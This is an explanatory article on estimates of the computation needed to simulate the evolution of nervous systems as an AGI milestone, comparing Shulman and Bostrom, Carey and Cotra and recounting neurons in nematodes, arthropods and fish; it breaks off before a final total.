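# The Compute Needed to Simulate the Evolution of the Human Brain as a Milestone for AI

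## What is the brain-evolution milestone?

The brain-evolution milestone is an estimate of how much computation it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems, from the first neurons to the human brain. Some forecasters use it as a rough guide to how much computing power it might take to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about the full range of human intellectual tasks. Evolution is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence, and it worked by a kind of search in which animals varied, some left more offspring than others, and the nervous systems of the successful ones spread. Computers can search too, but it is an open question whether enough computation to repeat evolution's search would be enough to build a comparable AI.

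The calculation behind the milestone comes from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). Its name comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for the research project AI Impacts. Carey listed the milestone alongside two much smaller amounts of computation that might also matter for AGI.

### Units of computation

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, for example, or in a brain over a childhood. FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which many older papers write as FLOPS, measures the speed of a chip or a brain.

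Carey reports his totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a whole day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. For example, OpenAI estimates that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP. This assumes that two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, ran at a third of that speed for about five and a half days.

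OpenAI aimed to get such figures right to within a factor of two or three. Estimates about brains and evolution are far less precise, so people usually express them in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is three orders of magnitude above 10^23, or a thousand times as much.

### Evolution and training as searches

Natural selection needs variation, which comes from mutation and the mixing of parents' genes, and selection, which happens because some variants leave more offspring than others. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* models this process in a much simpler form, using a program that grows a pattern of coloured cells from a single cell by following a table of rules. The search for longer-lived patterns requires no understanding of why a given table works. It starts with a table under which every pattern dies at once, then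 repeatedly changes one entry at random and keeps the change if the pattern survives for longer without growing forever.

Programmers use the same process in evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate solutions, score them and keep the better ones. The scoring test is called the fitness function, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that it typically takes the most compute to run. To score a new brain design, the computer has to simulate the brain as it develops, learns and acts. That is why the milestone counts the activity of neurons and not simply the number of animals that ever lived.

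Training an AI system is also a search. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training looks for values that make the program perform well. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The network started with random parameters and played against itself. Before each move, the program looked ahead through possible continuations and usually found a stronger move than the network's first choice. The network was then trained to match those stronger moves and predict the winner. This was done by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which computes how each parameter affects the error and adjusts all of them to reduce it. The adjusted network then played the next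 batch of games. Mutations are not directed towards improvement in this way, and people disagree about whether that difference undermines the comparison with evolution.

### Carey's three milestones

OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Carey wanted to know how long anyone could afford to continue this trend, and which amounts of computation arguably relevant to AGI it would pass before the money ran out. He acknowledged a weakness in the exercise, that nobody agrees on which amounts are relevant, and offered three candidates.

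The human-childhood milestone is the computation it would take to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Carey reasons that an AI with that much computation should be able to learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old. This holds only under the large assumptions that the AI also has a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data. He took the brain's speed to be 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected. That is a thousand petaflop/s, so eighteen years (6,570 days) comes to about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, or 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Carey rounds this to 7 million petaflop/s-days.

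His estimates for the childhood range from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days around that median. The low end uses an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and AlphaGo Zero had already passed it, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days by Carey's figure. The high end assumes a simulation that tracks the brain's metabolism, which needs 10^25 FLOP/s. Much of the spread comes from how much biological detail is simulated. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour and 10^25 for the metabolism. It also warns that some of the other published figures it lists do not look credible.

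The median of 10^18 FLOP/s is less reliable than it looks. Carey's footnote derives it by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1.2 million FLOP/s each, which gives 1.2 × 10^17. The error matters little because the range spans more than eleven orders of magnitude, and 10^18 does match the spiking-neuron figure. A more serious worry, which Carey acknowledges, is that simulating a brain may take far more computation than the brain itself uses for thinking. A later report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, gave a best guess of around 10^15 FLOP/s for one type of brain model, and less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Its author stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the childhood milestone would be a thousand times smaller, or between three and four times the computation Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero.

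Carey uses the AlphaGo Zero-games milestone to address the objection that the childhood figure is too low because AI systems learn more slowly than people. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, so Carey counts only about 2.5 million games. A person playing that many without a break, at an hour each, would take 285 years. Running the same simulated brain for 285 years instead of eighteen takes sixteen times as much compute, about 100 million petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

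This estimate is an odd hybrid because it takes the number of games from a machine and the compute per hour from a brain. The number of games also depends heavily on what the learner starts with. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions of AlphaGo first studied games between human players, and by Carey's count the original AlphaGo used about a tenth as many games. A human infant also starts with an advantage, a brain that evolution has shaped for learning, and neither the eighteen years nor the 285 include the compute needed to evolve that brain.

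The brain-evolution milestone includes the compute needed to simulate all neural evolution. Following Shulman and Bostrom, Carey estimates this at 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The range is wide entirely because of uncertainty about how much computation simulating one neuron takes. Carey calls this milestone the more conservative one, meaning it is less likely to make AGI look too easy, and he judged it far out of reach of the trend that OpenAI had described.

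| Milestone | What the computer simulates | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | One human brain for 18 years | 7 million (range 200 to 7 × 10^13) | 5.7 × 10^26 (range 1.7 × 10^22 to 5.7 × 10^33) |
| AlphaGo Zero games | One human brain for 285 years | 100 million (range 3,000 to 10^15) | 9 × 10^27 (range 2.7 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^34) |
| Brain evolution | All nervous systems for a billion years | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |

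The petaflop/s-day figures for childhood and for evolution are Carey's, and the others come from multiplying his inputs. Even if the brain has to be simulated at the metabolic level and run for 285 years, the total is more than three million times smaller than the lowest figure for evolution, so simulating a human brain in finer detail would not close the gap.

The extra computation is used to discover the algorithm. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) explains that hardware as fast as a brain is not enough for human-level AI unless the software uses it as well as the brain does. Otherwise, better hardware has to make up for worse software. The childhood milestone assumes good software. In a rerun of evolution, the search is supposed to find that software, so the programmers would not have to understand intelligence beforehand. They would still have to write the fitness function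 and build a world for the simulated animals. Carey's figure covers only the animals' nervous systems.

### Prediction, upper bound or measure of difficulty

People who cite the evolution figure sometimes mean different things by it, and evidence that refutes one use may not affect another.

Some treat the milestone as a prediction that training a sufficiently capable AI will take about as much computation as evolution did. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, by which she means AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, includes such a prediction among its six hypotheses. This hypothesis, the evolution anchor, sets the computation for training transformative AI equal to the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Another of the six, the lifetime anchor, uses the computation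 of a single brain as it matures and closely resembles Carey's childhood milestone. Such predictions can be too high or too low. For example, if a laboratory trained a human-level system with 10^30 FLOP, the evolution anchor would be too high by eleven orders of magnitude.

That result would not undermine the figure as an upper bound. The claim is only that 10^41 FLOP, or 10^51, would be enough, because a search of that size has worked once. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar view of Cotra's whole method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms of it that he has heard. The bound could still be too low, because a second run might fail. Evolution on Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky, or the animals' bodies and surroundings may have done essential work that a count of neural activity leaves out. A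 bound this high is also compatible with almost any date for AGI, including a very early one.

The figure can also serve as a measure of how hard the problem is, which does not require anyone to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments from evolution to AI. The first is that engineers will be able to run an evolutionary search on fast enough computers, so the number of FLOP is decisive. The second is that if evolution, a blind process, found human intelligence without extraordinary luck, then designs for intelligence cannot be very rare or hard to find, and competent engineers should be able to find one using whatever method they choose. For the second argument, the FLOP count only roughly indicates how much searching evolution had to do. The argument depends instead on two assumptions that more computing power cannot establish: that Earth was not a freak case, and that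 human engineers can solve a problem that evolution could solve.

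## Why would evolution tell us how hard it is to build AI?

People argued from evolution to AI for decades before Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation evolution had used. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI research with the early attempts at flight. Birds, bats and insects had already shown that something heavier than air could fly. Engineers struggled while their engines were too weak for their weight, but within a few decades of the first successes, their aircraft outperformed birds. Moravec thought that animal brains similarly proved that intelligent machines were possible, and that AI researchers also lacked power, in their case computing power.

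Moravec estimated that AI researchers had about a million times too little computing power. By his estimate, the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a million-pixel image. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, took at least 160 seconds to perform one such operation. Moravec thought the gap could close in ten years, but AI laboratories did not close it. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, complained that advanced AI systems had been stuck for several decades at a million instructions per second, about the level of an insect.

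That million-fold gap is between a computer and one working brain, so it concerns the computing power needed to run an intelligence, not to find one. Moravec separately used evolution as evidence about how hard it is to design one. If something has evolved, he wrote, then designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task".

Moravec's reason was that evolution and engineering face the same problem. The number of ways to combine components grows exponentially with the number of components, so searching through whole designs soon becomes hopeless. Building in stages takes far fewer trials. Thirty components with two options each have about a billion combinations, but six groups of five, each perfected separately, need only 192 trials. Evolution built cells out of proteins and organs out of cells, so a path of manageable steps to intelligence must exist. People also proceed by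 trial and error, but they can exchange ideas and predict the outcome of simple trials, and he judged that civilisation was developing new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than evolution had.

This is suggestive but leaves a lot open. Working in stages helps only if there is some way to tell whether a half-finished design is any good, and evolution's stages may be of no use to an engineer. Showing that a problem is "not impossibly difficult" also doesn't establish when people will solve it. In 1976, for example, nobody could build a living cell, even though nature was full of them.

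An early critic of Moravec believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), the critic also saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. On this view, brains may still show that AI is possible, but faster computers will not necessarily lead to the missing ideas.

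### Legg and Chalmers

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) set out to show only that nobody could rule out intelligent machines in the foreseeable future. He pointed out that biology tightly constrains brains. A human brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and by Legg's figures the wires on a microchip carry them four million times faster. Engineers can therefore try designs that would be too heavy or need too much energy for any animal, but they still have to work out which program to run on this better hardware.

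According to Shulman and Bostrom, Legg also argued that because nervous systems are less than a billion years old, people who care only about intelligence have much less of evolution's work to repeat. He accepted that evolution's full computational resources were far out of reach, but hoped that a more selective search would need far less time and computation.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the evolutionary argument into two premises:

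1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster prevents it or people choose not to build it. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. He thinks humans should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked.

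Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can replicate, needed an enormous amount of luck, or followed a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate. He therefore suggests a stricter version in which evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and he counts extraordinary luck as a miracle. Someone who thinks humans arose by extraordinary luck now has to deny the first premise instead of the second. The rewording helps to show where the disagreement is, but it gives no new evidence that luck played a small part. It also does little to answer the objection about a complicated history, which could be entirely mechanical and still impossible to repeat.

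This argument includes no estimate of computation. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Artificial evolution was one of several routes he considered, along with machine learning, writing the program directly and simulating a brain neuron by neuron.

### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments, either of which could support Chalmers's second premise. What they call the argument from problem difficulty relies on capable engineers, while the argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on fast computers. The names in the left-hand column below are shorthand for Shulman and Bostrom's numbered premises.

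| | Problem difficulty | Evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
| No-luck premise | If evolution produced it, then producing it was "non-hard" for evolution | The same |
| Engineering premise | If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers | Not needed |
| Computing premise | Not needed | Computers will before long be fast enough to match evolution's search on a human timescale |
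| Timing premise | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long | Already part of the computing premise |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long | Evolutionary algorithms will produce human-level AI before long |

"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that most planets with life would also produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom regard the starting point as well established and grant the timing premise, which leaves the other three premises in dispute.

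The brain-evolution milestone is part of the premise about computing, and the argument from problem difficulty does not use that premise. Even if 10^41 FLOP always remained too expensive, engineers might still build AI with a method that needs less compute, just as they built aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of birds.

The two arguments are separate only if some method of building AI needs less compute than evolution's search. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an imagined sceptic who takes the opposite view about flying machines. The sceptic reasons that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals to evolve, so perhaps engineers would have to build a large population of machines, watch them crash and adjust the blueprints each time. This was wrong about aeroplanes. If a similar sceptic were right about minds, engineers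 would need something like evolution's search, and an unreachable compute figure would damage both arguments.

The engineering premise therefore needs support, which Shulman and Bostrom insist must come from outside the evolutionary argument. A blind process's success at a problem suggests that engineers can solve it too, but only if we already have some reason to trust engineers with problems of that kind. Otherwise the argument assumes much of what it is supposed to prove.

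Someone who expects AI researchers to solve even problems that blind evolution could not solve does not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect AI anyway. The argument matters mainly to people with an intermediate view, who think engineers can probably manage what evolution managed but are unsure about anything harder.

That intermediate view is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Moravec's example of flight is one case in its favour, and human foresight is an advantage. But Chalmers acknowledges that the pioneers of one AI method after another made optimistic predictions that failed, and that many of these predictions did not look obviously unreasonable at the time. He still gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100, though he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

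### From "evolution did it" to a number of FLOP

Evolution's success shows that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to build AI only if that figure accurately counts the computation neurons have done and the programmers have a search procedure that works as well as evolution's. The simulated animals also need a suitable environment to live in, and evolution's success cannot have depended on extraordinary luck.

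Evolution also improved its own search methods, which is easy to overlook because natural selection sounds so simple. Moravec describes sex and death from old age as refinements that helped species adapt faster, building on a genetic code that was already modular and easy to mutate. His timeline puts sex in animals before the first neuron. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum's point that the organisation of the genome may itself be a valuable way to represent designs for an evolutionary search. A count that starts with the first neurons leaves out the compute evolution used to develop all of this. A programmer would have to supply a substitute, and with a poor one the same number of FLOP could achieve much less.

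This is why the computing premise refers to evolution's "cumulative optimization power" rather than just its FLOP. Optimization power is roughly how much improvement a search achieves, and computation is only a proxy for it. The proxy can mislead in either direction, since a good engineer might also get more improvement per FLOP than evolution did.

Carey's figure leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' world. That may be small if a simple artificial world is enough, but it could be far more than the compute needed to simulate their brains if the animals need something close to the real world.

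The compute needed to repeat evolution's success depends on how lucky evolution was. Suppose that one run of evolution takes *C* FLOP and produces human-level intelligence with probability *p*. A success takes 1/*p* runs on average, so the expected compute is *C*/*p*. If *C* is 10^41 and one run in a thousand succeeds, the expected compute is 10^44 FLOP, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 runs. Programmers could use less compute by abandoning bad runs early, if they could recognise them. Treating 10^41 FLOP as sufficient assumes that *p* is close to one. Evolution's success on Earth does not establish this, because any species able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however small *p* was.

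The possibility that humans were a rare accident is therefore an objection to the no-luck premise, and it threatens both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments. Most other disputes about the milestone concern only the computing premise. That premise is harder to satisfy if simulating neurons, bodies or environments takes more compute than estimated, or if artificial evolution tends to stall where natural evolution kept going. Legg's point that engineers could skip much of evolution's work helps defend the computing premise.

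One objection is that modern AI training is too unlike evolution for the comparison to be useful. This is an objection to Cotra's evolution anchor, which is a prediction about training rather than a claim that a rerun of evolution would work. It doesn't apply to any of these premises, and someone who rejects the anchor could even see better training methods as evidence for the engineering premise.

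Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the argument from evolutionary algorithms can succeed. They estimate that the fastest supercomputer of 2012 was fifteen to twenty-eight orders of magnitude too slow to rerun evolution in a year. They assume that computers gain an order of magnitude in power about every 6.7 years, or roughly fifteen in a century. A century of progress would therefore almost close the gap at the low end of their range, but leave thirteen orders of magnitude at the high end. A more efficient search could close some or all of the remaining gap. They are confident that large savings are possible but found no good basis for estimating them, and said that for all anyone knew the savings might be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

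They are more favourable to the argument from problem difficulty. They conclude that the no-luck premise survives the objection from selection effects, with moderate to strong support depending on how one reasons about being an observer. They think evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible. They call the engineering premise essential but leave it outside the scope of their paper, and suggest that computer scientists could help assess it by finding out how easily ordinary programming can reproduce the functions of evolved designs in various domains.

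## How much computing have animal brains done since the first neurons?

The computing premise needs a figure for how much computation animal brains have done, which nobody can measure directly. The usual estimate multiplies three quantities:

*total FLOP = neurons alive at a typical moment × FLOP/s per neuron × seconds since the first neurons*

Shulman and Bostrom chose values for all three in 2012, Carey calculated totals from them in 2018, and Cotra made her own estimate in 2020. Carey's lowest total and Cotra's best guess are both close to 10^41 FLOP. The match is largely a coincidence rather than confirmation, because Carey's low figure assumes a huge number of neurons that each do very little computing, while Cotra's assumes far fewer neurons that each do more.

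### Shulman and Bostrom's insects

Shulman and Bostrom count only creatures with nervous systems. This excludes bacteria and other simple cells, of which the world has about 5 × 10^30, and leaves a much smaller number of animals, including some 10^19 insects. (Whether all these animals are relevant to human intelligence is a separate question.)

Shulman and Bostrom base their estimate on insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They assume that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, though they know this is probably too generous, and multiply 10^19 insects by 10^5 neurons each to get 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (tiny crustaceans) and other animals, for a total of 10^25.

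Humans make almost no difference to this count. Before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so they had at most one ten-millionth of the total neurons.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom consider four levels:

- A very simple model of a single neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s.
- A Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s.
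- A multicompartmental model, which divides the neuron into many segments and simulates each one, takes another three or four orders of magnitude, or up to about 10^10 FLOP/s.
- A model that treats groups of neurons as single units may take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model, or as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

The estimate covers a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. The simulation is meant to finish in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than evolution did. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, the computer needs 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s. At 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, it needs 10^44 FLOP/s.

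But Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end is a thousand times too small. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to use only 0.001 FLOP/s, or one arithmetic operation every seventeen minutes, which is less than any of their models assumes. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the most abstract models twice, but this is a guess because they do not show the intermediate steps.

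The error makes the most optimistic case look closer than it is. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, which was eighteen orders of magnitude too slow at the low end, not fifteen. A century of hardware progress would almost close the published gap, but under the corrected figure computers would still be about a thousand times too slow and would need roughly another twenty years. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that a straightforward rerun of evolution would remain out of reach even after a century of progress.

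### From a speed to a total

Carey starts from the same inputs but calculates the total computation. He multiplies 10^25 neurons by a billion years of 365 days. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, this gives about 3.65 × 10^36 FLOP/s-days, or 3.65 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days. Multiplying by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. At 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, the total is about 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

Carey does not mention the error in the published range, but his totals avoid it because he calculated them from the inputs. A computer would have to run at 10^34 FLOP/s to do 3 × 10^41 FLOP in a year, which agrees with the corrected low end. A total is also easier to compare with an AI training run, since it doesn't depend on how long the computation is allowed to take.

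Carey's evolution figures are harder to compare with his childhood milestone. He notes in a footnote that the estimates of compute per neuron he took from Shulman and Bostrom are two or three orders of magnitude lower than those implied by the brain estimates he used for childhood. His median for childhood, 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain of 10^11 neurons, is ten million FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, evolution would take about 3 × 10^48 FLOP.

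A fairer comparison assumes the same amount of computation per neuron for both milestones, so that this amount cancels out. A neuron-year is one neuron living for one year, so eighteen years of a brain with 10^11 neurons is 1.8 × 10^12 neuron-years. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give 10^34 neuron-years for evolution. On those inputs, rerunning evolution takes as much computation as about 6 × 10^21 childhoods.

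### Cotra's worms

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) bases its estimate on nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra reasons that the first neurons appeared at about the time animals split from other complex life, roughly 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she treats as 10^16.

Cotra assumed an average population of 10^21 nematodes over evolutionary history. This is the middle of the range of 10^20 to 10^22 living nematodes given in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a compilation by the writer Brian Tomasik. She assumed that each animal did about 10,000 FLOP/s, based on the well-studied nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 7,500 synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. The whole population therefore did 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over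 10^16 seconds.

Cotra used worms to stand in for the ancestors of humans, and she also considered human brains. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, together do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But the human population was tiny for almost all of the relevant period, while she thought the number of animals with very small nervous systems had probably stayed about the same. She concluded that the average ancestor was small and did very little computation.

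This comparison leaves out the animals between worms and people, including insects and fish, which turn out to matter. Cotra acknowledged that her estimate was rough. She had spent less time on this hypothesis than on her others and expected that more research could easily improve the inputs. She also thought the total might be too low, partly because it ignores the forerunners of neurons and the chemistry inside cells.

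Later accounts sometimes misquote her figure as 10^43 or 10^45 FLOP. With her other inputs unchanged, each worm would have to do a million FLOP/s for the total to reach 10^43, and a hundred million for it to reach 10^45.

### Why two of the estimates agree

The table gives the three calculations in the same units. Cotra does not state a number of neurons or the compute per neuron, so those entries are calculated by assuming that each of her animals has 302 neurons, like *C. elegans*.

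| | Shulman and Bostrom | Carey | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at once | 10^19 insects, then ten times the neurons to allow for other animals | The same | 10^21 nematode-like animals |
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1 to 10^10 | 1 to 10^10 | About 33 |
| FLOP/s for all animals | 10^25 to 10^35 | 10^25 to 10^35 | 10^25 |
| Duration in seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
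| FLOP/s needed for a one-year rerun | 10^34 to 10^44 (published as 10^31 to 10^44) | 10^34 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^41 |

Cotra's estimate and the low ends of the other two all have the world's animals doing 10^25 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom assume 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, while Cotra reaches the same total with about 33 times fewer neurons, each doing about 33 times as much. Carey's low figure would have been 10^43 FLOP if he had used Cotra's FLOP/s per neuron, and Cotra's estimate would have been 3 × 10^39 FLOP if she had used 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

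The two figures are close, but they are also different kinds of estimate. Cotra's 10^41 is a central guess, while Carey's 3 × 10^41 is the bottom of a range that spans ten orders of magnitude. The midpoint of that range on a log scale is about 3 × 10^46, which is more than five orders of magnitude above Cotra's guess.

### What does a neuron cost?

The simulation models on Shulman and Bostrom's list were built to reproduce what neurons do at different levels of detail. Rerunning evolution requires only enough detail for the simulated brains to behave as intelligently as real ones, which could take much less computation than simulating every cell's full electrical behaviour.

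Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is about that question. His median is 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 12,000 FLOP/s for each of the human brain's approximately 86 billion neurons. He warns that the median is not an estimate of the one true computational equivalent of a brain. The per-neuron figure is twelve times that of the very simple model and a hundredth of that of the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

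At 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, a human brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. In his report, Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than that. If he is right, the corresponding total of 3 × 10^51 FLOP is close to a worst case, at least for compute per neuron, and should get less weight than the lower figures.

His compute estimate for a human neuron is still about 350 times what Cotra's estimate implies for a worm neuron. Most of that difference comes from the number of synapses. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron, while *C. elegans* has about 25 per neuron. Each human synapse receives a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, according to Carlsmith's report, which Cotra cites.

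The two estimates are much closer per synapse. Cotra's estimate for the worm is a little over 1 FLOP/s per synapse, and Carlsmith's median for the human brain works out to between 1 and 10. So computation per neuron isn't the same in every animal, and the total number of neurons across worms, insects and fish may be a poor guide to how much computation they do.

### Counting the neurons again

Better counts of the animals are available. *How many neurons are there?* (Ray, 2017) estimates that 10^23 to 10^24 neurons are alive today, ten to a hundred times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also advised Cotra, commissioned the estimate.

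Ray found the population of each large group of animals and multiplied it by the neuron count of a typical species whose neurons someone had counted. In the full version on Eukaryote Writes Blog, nematodes, fish, and small land arthropods such as insects, spiders and mites have most of the neurons, in roughly equal shares. Animals known for their intelligence have a very small share. Ray estimates that humans have about 6 × 10^20 neurons in total, other mammals at most 5 × 10^20, and birds about 7 × 10^19, so even today humans have fewer than one in every few hundred of the world's neurons.

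Ray's summary gives a total of 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, but her main text gives 1 to 3 × 10^24. The difference seems to come from an error in the nematode figures. The main text puts the number of nematode neurons as high as 2.73 × 10^24. At 302 neurons each, that would require 9.03 × 10^21 sea-floor nematodes, but the text reports only 9.03 × 10^19. The summary is probably more reliable.

#### Nematodes

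Biologists have since published much larger surveys. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2019) used 6,759 soil samples from every continent, whereas Ray's main source for soil had twelve sites. The researchers counted the worms under a microscope and trained a statistical model to predict worm numbers from climate, soil and vegetation. The model's estimate of the world total was 4.4 × 10^20, give or take 0.64 × 10^20. Its predictions for individual places are much less reliable, because worm numbers vary greatly even within one site. A later abstract, *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther), gave the same total.

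At 302 neurons each, these worms have about 1.3 × 10^23 neurons in total. The survey covers only the top 15 centimetres of soil. Ray doubled his count for the top 10 centimetres to allow for deeper worms, and doing the same here would add another 1.3 × 10^23 neurons. Cotra's figure of 10^21 animals looks reasonable beside these numbers, since it also has to cover the sea floor.

#### Arthropods

Shulman and Bostrom took their figure of 10^19 insects from a 1952 source, and it has held up well as a count of animals. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) collected about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites and also estimated that there are 10^19 soil arthropods, to within a factor of two.

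But Rosenberg and colleagues found that more than 95% of these animals are mites and springtails, which are much smaller than fruit flies and presumably have much smaller brains. Mites are relatives of spiders, and springtails are tiny wingless animals that biologists no longer classify as insects. Ray had already noticed that older counts of "insects" included both.

Nobody seems to have counted a springtail's neurons. Ray uses 5,800, which Tomasik estimated by scaling down a fruit fly's neuron count in proportion to body size. If every mite and springtail has that many, together they have about 5.5 × 10^22 neurons. The remaining 5% of soil arthropods, at 100,000 neurons each, have at most another 5 × 10^22. The total is about 10^23, a tenth of what Shulman and Bostrom got by assuming that every animal has as many neurons as a fruit fly.

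Even 5,800 neurons may be too many for a mite, as a commenter on *Small animals have enormous brains for their size* suggested. The commenter assumed that a mite has at least as many neurons as *C. elegans*, which has 302. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that mites make up about two-thirds of the combined mite and springtail population, so using 302 for mites would cut the arthropod total by about a third.

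Arthropods that live above ground are harder to count, but they probably don't change the result much. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate their total dry weight at about 50 million tonnes and the dry weight of an average soil ant at 0.84 milligrams. If the above-ground arthropods were all ants of that size, there would be about 6 × 10^16 of them, with about 1.5 × 10^22 neurons in total.

#### Fish

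Ray started from an acoustic survey that found about ten billion tonnes of fish in the oceans, most of them at depths of 200 to 1,000 metres. Their total number of neurons depends on their size, because small animals have more brain for their weight. If uncaught fish are about the same size as caught ones, all fish together have about 4 × 10^22 neurons. If uncaught fish are nearly all tiny, like the bristlemouth, a very common deep-sea fish about four centimetres long, the total is about 1.4 × 10^23. Both figures rely on neuron counts from one small species, the zebrafish.

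Combining the newer surveys with Ray's figures for the oceans gives the following total:

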